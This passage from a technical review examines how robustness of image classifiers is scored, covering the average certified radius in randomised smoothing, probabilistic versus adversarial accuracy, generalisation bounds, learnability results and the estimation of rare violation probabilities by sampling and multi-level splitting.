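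The number of copies also limits the certified radius. Even if the classifier gives all n copies the same answer, the lower limit on p_A is α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.1%, the certified radius therefore cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

When the majority answer is the true label, p_A is one minus the violation probability of the base classifier under Gaussian noise, so

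R = σΦ⁻¹(1 − v(x))

The worst-case guarantee for g therefore comes from converting a violation probability for f into a distance. This is why researchers usually train f on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply when f is trained only on clean images.

### Why easy inputs dominate the average

Papers usually report certified accuracy at a radius r, the share of test inputs that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, found curves of certified accuracy against r hard to compare, because one network often has higher accuracy at small radii and another at large ones. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, their training method, also called MACER, beat an earlier one at radii up to 0.5, but at 0.75 its certified accuracy was 43%, against 47% for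 the earlier method. To get a single number, they averaged the certified radius over the test set, counting misclassified images as zero. This average equals the area under the curve.

With σ = 0.5, the conversion from p_A to a radius works out as follows:

| Change in p_A | Certified radius before | Certified radius after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 1.16 | 1.55 | 0.38 |

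In the second row, the probability rises less than a tenth as much, but the radius grows three times as much. The slope of the curve is 2.5σ at p_A = 0.5 and, as Sun and colleagues point out, exceeds 1,000σ close to p_A = 1. Below 0.5 the slope is zero, so raising p_A from 0.1 to 0.4 doesn't increase the radius. One image at the 100,000-copy cap adds as much to the average as about fifteen images with a p_A of 0.6.

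The steep slope is a problem only when radii are averaged. For a single input, going from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the base classifier's errors under noise by a factor of ten, and an attacker does have to go further to change g's answer. Sun and colleagues also grant that a larger reward for improving easy inputs does not mean those inputs are easier to improve.

An earlier experiment showed how much the average certified radius can hide. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) trained and smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers at seven noise levels, four of which appear below.

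| σ | Average radius, all images | Average radius, correctly classified images | Accuracy on the worst class | Accuracy on the best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 20.8% | 72.8% |
| 3.00 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 1.2% | 41.0% |

The average certified radius peaks at around σ = 0.5 and then falls, because stronger noise allows larger radii but makes more images unrecognisable. It is nearly the same at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, although accuracy on the worst class halves between them. It is also higher at σ = 3.00 than at σ = 0.12, although the share of images classified correctly is only about 18% at σ = 3.00, compared with 82% at σ = 0.12. These shares come from dividing the average radius over all images by the average over correctly classified images. Few users would choose the σ = 3.00 classifier unless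 they expected very large attacks and could accept wrong answers most of the time.

Mohapatra and colleagues trace the uneven class accuracies to smoothing itself. If a class occupies a small enclosed region of the input space, strong noise pushes most copies of an input out of that region, so the region shrinks in the smoothed classifier.

### A constant classifier with an unlimited score

Sun and colleagues proved that the average certified radius has no upper limit even for a useless classifier. Take a classifier that gives every input the same label, and choose the most common label in the dataset. With K classes, at least 1/K of the inputs have that label. The noise never changes the answer, so each of these inputs gets the largest radius that the number of copies n allows, and

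average certified radius ≥ (1/K) × σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

As n grows, α^(1/n) approaches 1 and the right-hand side grows without limit. All the certificates are correct, because no change to the input alters a constant classifier's answer.

The theorem matters little in practice for CIFAR-10 at ordinary settings, because the constant classifier's score grows so slowly with the number of copies. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies of each image, it scores 0.19, against 0.56 for a network trained on Gaussian noise. It would need more than 10²⁹ copies to match that network. Raising σ increases its score much faster, since noise doesn't change a constant classifier's output. At σ = 2.5 and 100,000 copies, it scores 0.95, more than any network in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. They compare networks only at the same σ, so no network can gain an advantage from a larger σ.

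With two classes, the problem appears at realistic settings. Using a balanced dataset and σ = 1, Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier with one whose p_A is 0.9 at every input.

| Noisy copies per input | Constant classifier | Classifier with p_A = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice, and the constant classifier stays ahead beyond 200 copies. Its score keeps growing with the number of copies, while the other classifier's can't exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or about 1.28. Yet after smoothing, the other classifier is right on every input and the constant one on only half. The network-wide violation probability of the base classifiers is 10% for the other classifier and 50% for the constant one, so it ranks them correctly for any number of copies.

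The ranking can change because a smaller sample shortens some radii more than others. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, found that cutting the number of copies by a factor of ten or a hundred commonly costs about 20% of the radius. Their approximation is

R ≈ σΦ⁻¹( p_A − z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n) )

where z is about 3.1 for α = 0.1%. Going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 shortens the radius by about 11% for an input with p_A = 0.9. For an input on which every copy agrees, the cap falls from 3.8σ to 2.5σ, a loss of 35%. A larger sample therefore favours networks with many very easy inputs.

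### Training methods that raised the average

To see whether the bias had affected research, Sun and colleagues compared five training methods with plain corruption training, which trains the network on images with Gaussian noise added. They certified every network with 100,000 noisy copies of each image. The table gives results for some of the CIFAR-10 networks at σ = 0.5. SmoothAdv adds adversarial attacks to the noisy training images, and CAT-RS trains differently on easy and hard images. The last row shows a method that Sun and colleagues built to exploit the score.

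| Training method | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption training | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

In these rows, accuracy at radius 0 falls as the average radius rises. All five published methods had lower accuracy at radius 0 than corruption training at all three noise levels tested. The distributions of p_A show the same shift, since more images have a p_A close to 0 and more have one close to 1. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that scores well on average but never learns some difficult faces.

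They also measured how strongly easy images (p_A above 0.5) and hard ones influence the network's parameters, using the average size of the gradient. The average for easy images was 0.45 times that for hard ones under corruption training, 4.28 times under CAT-RS, and between 0.78 and 1.00 times under the other three methods measured.

Their own method was a direct test of whether neglecting hard images is enough to get a leading score. It changes corruption training in three ways:

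- Partway through training, it discards every image whose p_A is below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. This left 91% of the training images at σ = 0.25, 80% at σ = 0.5 and 58% at σ = 1.0.
- It shows the network images with a larger approximate certified radius more often, up to about 1.6 times as often as the rest.
- When a noisy copy causes no error, an attack turns the noise in a worse direction without changing its length. Copies that already cause errors stay as they are, so the extra effort goes to the easy images.

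The resulting networks had the highest average certified radius at all three noise levels on CIFAR-10. At σ = 1.0 the method clearly beat CAT-RS, 0.844 to 0.815, even though it had discarded 42% of the training images. At the other two levels the lead was negligible. At σ = 0.25 the reported score was 0.564, against 0.562 for CAT-RS, but the mean over three repeated runs was 0.561. On ImageNet the method achieved 85% to 97% of the best method's gain over corruption training.

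At σ = 0.25, discarding hard images, with no other change, raised the average radius from 0.486 to 0.515 and barely changed accuracy at radius 0, which went from 81.3% to 81.2%. The attack on the noise, used alone, lowered that accuracy to 76.7%. At σ = 1.0, each of these steps lowered it by between four and five points. Much of the loss in accuracy at small radii therefore comes from increasing the radii of easy images, rather than from leaving out hard ones.

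### Did the score cause the bias?

Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024, ten of which adapted the network itself and claimed a new record. Eight of these reported the average certified radius, and seven claimed the record without improving certified accuracy at every radius. So the average certified radius influenced which methods counted as progress.

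It is less clear that the methods do worse on hard images because of the score. SmoothAdv dates from 2019, a year before researchers began to report the average radius, and it has the same drop in accuracy at small radii. Training a network to resist larger attacks may reduce accuracy on hard images, whatever score researchers use. The methods also improved results at large radii. CAT-RS certifies 27.1% of images at radius 1.5, nearly three times as many as corruption training, so a user who expects attacks of that size should prefer it. Sun and colleagues agree that the field has made progress.

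The size of the loss also depends on how good the corruption training is. In the MACER paper, Zhai and colleagues reported an accuracy at radius 0 of 81% for MACER and 75% for corruption training, at σ = 0.25. Sun and colleagues instead found 78.7% for MACER and 81.3% for corruption training. Their corruption training used four noisy copies of each image at every step, which probably explains much of its better result. Against the weaker baseline, MACER seemed to improve accuracy at every radius, so the loss did not show.

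### The distribution of p_A as a replacement

Sun and colleagues propose reporting the whole distribution of p_A over the test inputs, estimated with many copies. For each value p between 0.5 and 1, they plot the share of inputs for which p_A is at least p. Here p_A must be the probability of the true label, or confident mistakes would count in the network's favour.

This is a distribution of per-input probabilities, and it is the same curve as probabilistic accuracy. An input has p_A of at least 1 − ρ exactly when its violation probability is at most ρ, so the share of such inputs is ProbAcc(ρ) for the base classifier under Gaussian noise. As *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) sets out, certified accuracy at radius r is the share of inputs with p_A above Φ(r/σ). Ignoring sampling error, this gives

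certified accuracy of g at radius r = ProbAcc(1 − Φ(r/σ)) of f

In randomised smoothing, a worst-case score for the smoothed classifier is also a probabilistic score for the base classifier. For σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the tolerance ρ is about 16%, so the 45.7% certified accuracy of corruption training in the table above also means that, for 45.7% of the images, the base classifier is right on at least 84% of noisy copies.

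The curve also removes the dependence on the number of copies. Suppose an engineer wants to certify a radius of 0.5 on a small device with σ = 1, only 100 copies and a 1% chance of error. Sun and colleagues calculate that an input then needs a p_A of at least 0.81. Their network reaches this on 31.6% of CIFAR-10 images, so the engineer can take that as its expected certified accuracy without running the network again. With 100,000 copies, the certified accuracy was 36.5%.

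The curve does not rank every pair of networks. Sun and colleagues consider one network better than another only if its curve is higher at every p from 0.5 to 1. By this rule, at σ = 0.5, CAT-RS beats a method called SmoothMix, but no method beats corruption training, which has the highest curve from 0.5 to about 0.65. Curves for different values of σ are not comparable, because the same p_A gives a different radius at each σ. To compare methods across values of σ, they recommend fixing a radius and reporting the best certified accuracy that a method achieves there with any σ.

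### What papers have reported since

There seems to be no published rebuttal, and practice since 2025 has been mixed. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), part of the same group, followed its advice in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* by giving their main results as certified accuracy at fixed radii. Their method lets the noise level vary from input to input, and on CIFAR-10 it achieved relative gains of 15.6% to 20.0% over earlier methods of this kind at radii between 0.5 and 1.0. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* still analyses the average radius alongside certified accuracy.

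The average radius can also influence the choice of settings, even when a paper reports other measures. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports accuracy at several radii, but one of its criteria for choosing σ is the area under the certified accuracy curve. Maximising that area is much the same as maximising the average radius.

Replacing the mean with the median doesn't always help. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports the median radius alongside certified accuracy at two fixed radii, using only 200 copies per input. On one of its datasets the median is 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826 for σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Each figure is 1.826σ, the largest radius that 200 copies can certify at α = 0.1%. At least half the inputs reached this cap, so the median reflects the sampling settings and doesn't show how far the robustness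 really extends.

### How much of the criticism applies to adversarial accuracy

Adversarial accuracy avoids the most serious of these problems because each input can add only 0 or 1 to the total. A constant classifier has an adversarial accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 at every perturbation size, and no choice of σ or sample size can raise it. An input that passes easily counts the same as one that barely passes, so it cannot offset fifteen failures. Sun and colleagues used certified accuracy at small radii to detect the harm that the average radius had masked.

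But a pass-or-fail score still changes only when an input crosses the threshold. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, raising p_A from 0.83 to 0.85 turns a fail into a pass, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 or from 0.85 to 0.999 leaves the score unchanged.

Which training method has the higher certified accuracy depends on the chosen radius here too. Corruption training scores 57.6% and CAT-RS 56.8% at a radius of 0.25, but at 0.5 corruption training scores 45.7% and CAT-RS 50.5%. Near the largest radius that can be certified, certified accuracy also depends on the number of noisy copies. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, that largest radius is about 0.95, so every network that Sun and colleagues tested at this noise level scores 0.0% at a radius of 1.0, however robust it is.

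## Evidence on how training-set scores carry over to new data

Most of the scores so far come from test images, which the networks did not see in training. A developer can adjust a network only on its training images, and it may do worse on new ones. This drop is called the generalisation gap. Wang and colleagues argue that the gap is much smaller for probabilistic scores than for adversarial ones, which gives them a second reason to prefer probabilistic scores when changes arise at random.

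Their argument concerns training. If robustness scores are much higher on training images than on new ones, a developer can make a network almost perfectly robust on the training images and still get poor robustness in use. This gap does not make a fixed network's robustness harder to measure, because its pass rate on 10,000 new images has a standard error of at most half a percentage point, whether the test uses an attack or random noise.

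### Why a training score can be too high

Suppose 1,024 classifiers guess at random between two labels for the same ten inputs. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so there is a 63% chance that at least one has a perfect score. If we select that classifier for its score, it will still get only about half of new inputs right. Training a network also selects by score, from a far larger set of candidates.

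Rademacher complexity measures how much room a set of functions F leaves for this kind of luck. For inputs x₁ to x_N it is

Rad(F) = (1/N) × average over σ of [ sup over f in F of Σ σₙ f(xₙ) ]

Each σₙ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the formula measures how closely the best function in F can match these random signs. The complexity is 0 if F contains only one function, because its matches and mismatches cancel on average, and 1 if F can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the inputs. If F contains only two classifiers, one that always answers +1 and one that always answers −1, the complexity is about 0.08 for 100 inputs and shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

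A standard theorem turns this into a limit on the gap. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the set satisfies

true risk − training risk ≤ 2 Rad(L) + 3√( log(2/δ) / (2N) )

Here risk means average loss, and L is the set of loss functions that the networks produce. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and δ = 1%, the last term is about 2 percentage points, and the rest depends on the complexity.

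### A bound for noise and a bound for attacks

Wang and colleagues extend this theorem to random noise. The developer makes C noisy copies of each training input and averages the loss over all of them. Suppose the loss changes by at most γ times as much as the network's output does. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

true risk under noise − training average ≤ 2γ × mean Rad(F) + 3√( log(2/δ) / (2N) )

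where the mean runs over the C noisy versions of the training set. With one copy per input the proof is short. A random input with random noise is itself a random input, from a blurred version of the original distribution, so the standard theorem applies directly. Several copies of the same input are not independent of one another, so Wang and colleagues treat each group of C copies as a single data point. That is why the last term contains N rather than N × C: extra noisy copies cannot replace extra inputs.

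Neither V nor cross-entropy, the usual training loss, meets the theorem's conditions. V comes from a loss that jumps from 0 to 1, so no γ exists for it, and cross-entropy has no upper limit. The ramp loss, which *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) uses for attacks, meets both conditions. It is 1 for a wrong answer and falls steadily to 0 as the right label's lead grows to a chosen size. Since it is never below the 0-or-1 loss, any upper limit on the ramp risk also holds for V.

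Wang and colleagues use a 2017 result by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky to see how the gap depends on the size of the network. The result bounds Rad(F) by an expression containing log(2d_max), where d_max is the width of the widest layer, including the input layer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bound on the gap under noise grows only with the logarithm of the width.

For attacks, Yin and colleagues proved a result in the opposite direction. It is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. An attacker who may move every pixel by ε will move each one against its weight, so

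worst value of y⟨w, x′⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁

where y is the true label, ⟨w, x⟩ the weighted total and ‖w‖₁ the sum of the absolute weights. If the Euclidean length of w is at most W, then ‖w‖₁ can be as large as W√d, where d is the number of pixels. Yin and colleagues proved that the Rademacher complexity under attack is therefore at least a constant times εW√(d/N). If the limit applies to ‖w‖₁ instead, the factor √d disappears.

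For neural networks, they fixed a limit r on how much all the layers together can stretch an input. They proved that

Rad(F under attack) ≥ c × r × ( ‖X‖/N + ε√(d/N) )

where c is a constant and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel values in the training set. Going from 784 pixels to 78,400 multiplies √d by 10, but log(2d) by only 1.6.

### What the comparison does not prove

Wang and colleagues give an upper limit on the gap, while Yin and colleagues give a lower limit on the complexity. High complexity weakens the upper limit on the gap, so a large gap is possible but not guaranteed. In their analysis, Wang and colleagues write only that the result suggests a larger gap, but their introduction is less careful and describes both results as bounds on the generalisation error.

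For a linear classifier, the attack subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin y⟨w, x⟩ of every input, in both the training data and new data. This term cancels when the average attacked margins on the two are compared. For any given classifier, the gap in average margin is therefore the same as it would be without an attack, even though the complexity now contains √d.

The cancellation stops once a loss such as the ramp is applied to the margin, so attacks may widen the gap in errors. But the lower limit doesn't cover that case either, because Yin and colleagues proved it for the network's worst-case output before any loss is applied. That limit grows indefinitely with d, while a loss between 0 and 1 has a complexity of at most one half, whatever d is. Yin and colleagues describe Rademacher complexity as a tight guide to the largest gap in a whole set of functions, but as tight for generalisation only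 "in many settings".

The contrast between log d and √d also depends on whether the length of the inputs is held fixed as d grows. The 2017 bound contains the same factor ‖X‖/N as the result for attacks. If the typical pixel value is a, this factor equals a√(d/N), so both results contain √d for ordinary images. With a at about 0.5 and ε = 8/255, the attack raises the lower limit of Yin and colleagues by only about 6%. Noise adds a similar term, because the bound is computed from the noisy images and uniform noise of up to ε on every pixel has a typical length of ε√(d/3). The growth is purely logarithmic only if the noisy inputs do not get longer as d increases, but noise of a fixed size on every pixel makes them longer.

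The bound is also too large to be useful. For 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 size and a single-layer network whose norms all equal 1, the 2017 formula gives a complexity of about 300, while the gap being bounded cannot exceed 1.

In experiments on MNIST, Yin and colleagues found that the adversarial gap grew with the number of input dimensions, and that penalising the sum of absolute weights reduced it. They also proved an upper bound on adversarial error for networks with one hidden layer, by replacing the exact worst-case loss with a larger one that is easier to compute. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) argues that such results apply to the substitute loss, so they cannot bound the adversarial gap itself.

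### A case where attacks provably require more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved a lower limit on the amount of training data needed for robustness on new inputs in a simple artificial problem. The problem has two classes, +1 and −1, with centres at θ and −θ in d dimensions, where θ has length √d. Each input is its class centre plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about d^(1/4) per coordinate. A single training example is enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% ordinary error. The same method needs about ε²√d examples to resist changes of up to ε per coordinate. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any learning algorithm has an expected adversarial error close to 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

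The formula for the attacked margin explains the difference. For d = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, ignoring constant factors, a classifier that uses one example as its weights has a typical margin of d = 10,000 on a new input. Its weights are mostly noise of size d^(1/4) = 10, so their absolute values sum to about 100,000 and the attack subtracts 25,000, which is enough to change the answer. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, so the attack subtracts less than the margin once n exceeds about 6.

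Random noise of the same size moves the margin by only about 150, because the random changes mostly cancel, so one example is still enough. The difference that Wang and colleagues expect does exist in this problem, where the data needed for adversarial robustness grows roughly as √d, while the data needed for robustness to noise does not grow with d.

A second artificial problem shows that the extra data needed for robustness does not depend on dimension alone. In this problem every coordinate is +1 or −1, much as most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white. Linear classifiers again need far more data to resist attacks than to classify unchanged inputs. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 removes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. Consistent with this, Schmidt and colleagues found only a small gap on MNIST, where their network reached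 around 90% adversarial accuracy.

### The gap on CIFAR-10

Schmidt and colleagues studied a CIFAR-10 network that was robust on nearly all its training images after PGD training. Wang and colleagues put its adversarial accuracy on those images at 97%, and Yin and colleagues at about 96%. On test images, Schmidt and colleagues got 47%, the best published result in 2018. The network classified about 87% of unchanged test images correctly, so most of the failure to generalise was specific to attacks.

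Wang and colleagues then measured the gap between training and test results for several scores on the same networks. They trained a wide residual network, a common design for photographs, in four ways, each for 30 passes through the data, and averaged the results over five runs. Each pair in the table gives the training score and then the test score, in per cent. The noise is uniform, and its size is measured in rescaled pixel values, so 0.157 is roughly 8/255 on the original scale.

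| Training method | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under noise of up to 0.157 | Accuracy under noise of up to 0.5 | Adversarial accuracy at 0.157 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.7 / 92.9 | 94.9 / 89.4 | 60.0 / 57.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Corruption training, 0.157 | 98.0 / 92.2 | 98.1 / 92.4 | 79.9 / 76.0 | 0.2 / 0.2 |
| Corruption training, 0.5 | 93.7 / 87.9 | 94.1 / 88.1 | 95.6 / 89.9 | 3.1 / 3.0 |
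| Adversarial training, 0.157 | 96.3 / 88.1 | 96.3 / 88.1 | 94.9 / 86.1 | 67.3 / 40.1 |

The last row is the most informative because it shows both large and small gaps for the same network. Under attack, the adversarially trained network scores 27.2 points lower on test images than on training images, but under noise of the same size it scores only 8.2 points lower. The gap is also 8.2 points on unchanged images, so the small noise does not widen it. The same is true of the network trained on noise of up to 0.157, which has a gap of 5.7 points under that noise and 5.8 without any.

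The other three networks have almost no gap in adversarial accuracy between training data and new data, but only because they fail on nearly all inputs in both. A small gap is useful only if the training score is also good.

The ratio of test error to training error is higher under noise than under attack. The network trained on noise of up to 0.157 errs on 1.9% of noisy training images and 7.6% of noisy test images, which is four times as many. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's error rate less than doubles, from 32.7% on training images to 59.9% on test images. A manufacturer who used training images to forecast failures under noise would underestimate them by a factor of four, even though the two error rates differ by less than six percentage points. Test images are needed to estimate error on new data under either noise or attack.

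Adding noise during training can also reduce overfitting. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with a loss that counted mistakes on the digit 8 a hundred times as heavily as mistakes on other digits. With ordinary training, the network soon overfitted. With Gaussian noise added, the training and test curves almost coincided, and the network's final test loss on noisy images was lower than the ordinary network's on clean images. But both networks trained for 1,000 passes, and stopping the ordinary one earlier would probably have narrowed the difference.

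The adversarial gap varies between networks. Schmidt and colleagues' network had a test accuracy of 47% and a gap of about 50 points, while Wang and colleagues' had a test accuracy of 40.1% and a gap of about 27 points, mainly because it fitted its training images less closely. According to *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, improvements by Gowal and colleagues in 2020 and Rebuffi and colleagues in 2021 left training accuracy at around 80% and test accuracy at about 60%. That gap of about 20 points is 30 points smaller than the gap between Schmidt and colleagues' 97% and 47%, with 13 points coming from higher test accuracy and 17 from lower training accuracy. The improved networks are several years old, so their gap is not an estimate for the best networks today. Zhang and colleagues have since compared gaps under both kinds of measure across their benchmark.

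### Which robustness scores can be learned from data?

A more general question in learning theory is whether any amount of training data guarantees a result close to the best classifier in a given set. For ordinary accuracy, this depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the set can produce every possible pattern of two labels. If the VC dimension is finite, the classifier with the fewest training errors will have accuracy close to the best in the set, given enough data.

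Adversarial accuracy on the training set may not carry over to new data. Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that for some sets of classifiers with finite VC dimension, every proper learning method fails, where a proper method is one that must return a classifier from the set. Ordinary network training is proper because it returns a network of the design it started with.

Robey and colleagues claim that probabilistic robustness avoids the problem, writing in their introduction that its sample complexity, the amount of data that learning needs, "is the same as" that of ordinary learning. Their theorem is much narrower. They prove only that, for any ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, there exists a set of classifiers for which adversarial learning needs a number of examples proportional to log₂(1/ρ₀), while learning at tolerance ρ needs only a constant number, for every ρ from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₀. The set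 depends on ρ₀, and the difference is modest for realistic tolerances. At ρ₀ = 0.1%, for example, log₂(1/ρ₀) is about 10.

However, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, proved that for every tolerance ρ below 1 there is a set of classifiers with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no proper method can learn when the score is ProbAcc(ρ). Their proof uses uniform noise in an ordinary ball around each input, so the result does not depend on an unusual choice of noise.

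Raman and colleagues' construction starts from m inputs whose balls do not overlap. In each ball, every classifier in the set errs on the same region, which has probability exactly ρ. Each classifier also errs on a tiny extra region in some of the balls, which raises its violation probability there to just above ρ, so those inputs fail. The other inputs pass because their violation probability is exactly ρ. The set includes a classifier for every possible pattern of passes and fails, so knowing the results on the training inputs does not help predict the results on the rest. They show that, for any proper method and any fixed sample size, there is such a set and a data distribution for which some classifier in the set passes on every input, but the method has at least a 1 in 7 chance of returning one that fails on more than an eighth of inputs.

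The difficulty comes entirely from the sharp threshold at ρ. The extra region in each ball has probability at most (1 − ρ)/2^m, which is less than 0.1% for m = 10. On these inputs, ProbAcc(ρ) ranges from 0% to 100% across the set, while V hardly varies.

V itself is learnable. Raman and colleagues proved that any set with finite VC dimension can be learned, simply by minimising the training average, if the loss at each input changes smoothly enough with the violation probability v(x). V meets this condition, and so does

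min( v(x)/ρ, 1 )

which rises steadily from 0 to 1 as v(x) goes from 0 to ρ and then stays at 1. This loss becomes stricter as ρ shrinks, but the data that their theorem requires grows roughly as 1/ρ². Lowering ρ from 10% to 1% raises the requirement about a hundredfold, which leaves no guarantee at all in the limit ρ = 0.

ProbAcc(ρ) also becomes learnable under a slightly weaker guarantee. A developer can train a classifier at a stricter tolerance ρ* and compare its performance at tolerance ρ with the best performance of any classifier in the set at ρ*. The data required then grows roughly as 1/(ρ − ρ*)².

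Raman and colleagues also show that adversarial training can give a guarantee about noise, even where it gives none about attacks. At every input,

1{ v(x) > ρ } ≤ min( v(x)/ρ, 1 ) ≤ 1{ some allowed change causes an error }

The middle quantity carries over from training data to new data. With enough data, the share of new inputs that fail at tolerance ρ is therefore at most slightly above the share of training inputs that an attacker can break. This bound holds for any noise distribution on the perturbation set, so the developer doesn't need to know the distribution in advance.

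The adversarially trained network of Wang and colleagues illustrates the idea, although the theorem covers only two-class problems and PGD may miss some errors. The network's adversarial accuracy was 67.3% on training images, far above the 40.1% it reached on new images. But it classified 88.1% of noisy test images correctly, so the 67.3% would have been a valid lower bound on its accuracy under noise. This bound can't exceed the training score, so if an attacker can make even the best classifier in a set fail on half of the inputs, the guarantee is at most about 50%.

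## Estimating violation probabilities by simulation and by proof

The violation probability at an input is an integral over hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the region where the network errs has no simple shape, so nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network. Researchers either estimate it by running the network on randomly changed copies of the input, or prove an upper bound on it. The difficulty of estimating it depends mostly on how rare the errors are. A violation probability of 5% takes seconds to estimate, but estimating one of 10⁻¹² requires special methods.

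### What plain sampling can measure

The simplest method is to draw n random changes to an input, run the network on each changed version and count the errors. If p is the true violation probability, the share of errors has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For small p this is a fraction 1/√(np) of p itself, so

samples needed for a relative error of 10% ≈ 100/p

Estimating a violation probability of 1% by simulation takes 10,000 samples, and estimating one of 10⁻⁹ takes 10¹¹. Webb and colleagues took about an hour to run five million samples through a network with two million parameters. At that speed, 10¹¹ samples would take more than two years.

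Often the samples contain no errors. The chance of seeing none in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So n error-free samples show, with 95% confidence, only that p is below 3/n. For a million samples, that limit is three in a million. For 99.9% confidence, the bound rises to 6.9/n, which is why Cohen and colleagues, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image, could never certify a radius beyond 3.8σ.

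The same arithmetic applies to probabilistic accuracy. To show that an image passes at a tolerance of 1%, a tester needs about 300 noisy copies without an error. With only 100 copies, an image whose violation probability is 2% has a 13% chance of producing no errors and passing by luck.

### Why the average over inputs is easier

The network-wide violation probability V needs far less work, because nobody has to know v(x) for any single image. If a tester adds one random change to each of N test images, every image gives one independent draw of an input together with its noise. The share of errors then has a standard error of

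√( V(1 − V)/N )

With 10,000 images and a V of 5%, this is 0.22 percentage points.

Making C noisy copies of each image changes the variance of the estimate to

(1/N) × [ variance of v(x) over the images + (1/C) × average of v(x)(1 − v(x)) ]

Only the second term shrinks as C grows. If the errors are spread evenly over the images, the first term is zero and 100 copies reduce the standard error from 0.22 points to 0.02. Extra copies don't reduce it at all if the errors all fall on images that fail every time, because the second term is then zero. The CIFAR-10 network that Robey and colleagues tested is much closer to this second case, so a tester with a fixed budget would do better to find more images than to add copies.

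This advantage disappears when errors are rare everywhere. If V is one in a million, estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 million images at one copy each, and the number of labelled images available is usually a much tighter limit than computing time.

### Multi-level splitting, step by step

To measure a tiny probability at a single input, Webb and colleagues adapted a method that Kahn and Harris published in 1951 for simulating how particles pass through a material. It replaces one rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. The property function s, which is zero or more when the network errs, measures how close each changed input is to an error. For a rising series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < 0,

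v(x) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0, given s ≥ the last level before 0)

Each factor is large enough to estimate from a moderate number of samples. The adaptive version chooses the levels as it runs:

1. Draw N changed inputs from the perturbation distribution and compute s for each.
2. Set the level at the value of s that the highest fraction ρ of the samples reach, or at zero if that value is above zero. Record the share of samples at or above the level as the next factor.
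3. Discard the samples below the level, and refill the set to N by copying survivors at random.
4. Move every sample M times by a Metropolis–Hastings rule. Under uniform noise, this means proposing a small random step and taking it only if the new point is still in the perturbation set and at or above the level.
5. Return to step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the factors together.

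Without step 4, the set would soon consist of identical copies of a few samples. The moves spread the copies over the whole region above the level, so that the next factor is based on new points. Webb and colleagues adjust the size of the proposed moves so that about 23% are accepted.

They also added a stopping rule, because the original method never ends if no errors exist. In that case, the level keeps rising towards the maximum of s, which is below zero. The running product can only fall, so they stop once it drops below a threshold P_min and report zero.

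In the two-pixel example, the network errs if δ₁ + δ₂ exceeds 1.8, so we can take s = δ₁ + δ₂ − 1.8 and work out the levels exactly. With ρ = 0.1, the first level is at δ₁ + δ₂ = 1.106, because a tenth of the square lies beyond that line. The second level is at 1.717, because a tenth of the region beyond the first level lies beyond it. Half of the region beyond the second level lies beyond 1.8. Multiplying these fractions gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5%, the correct violation probability.

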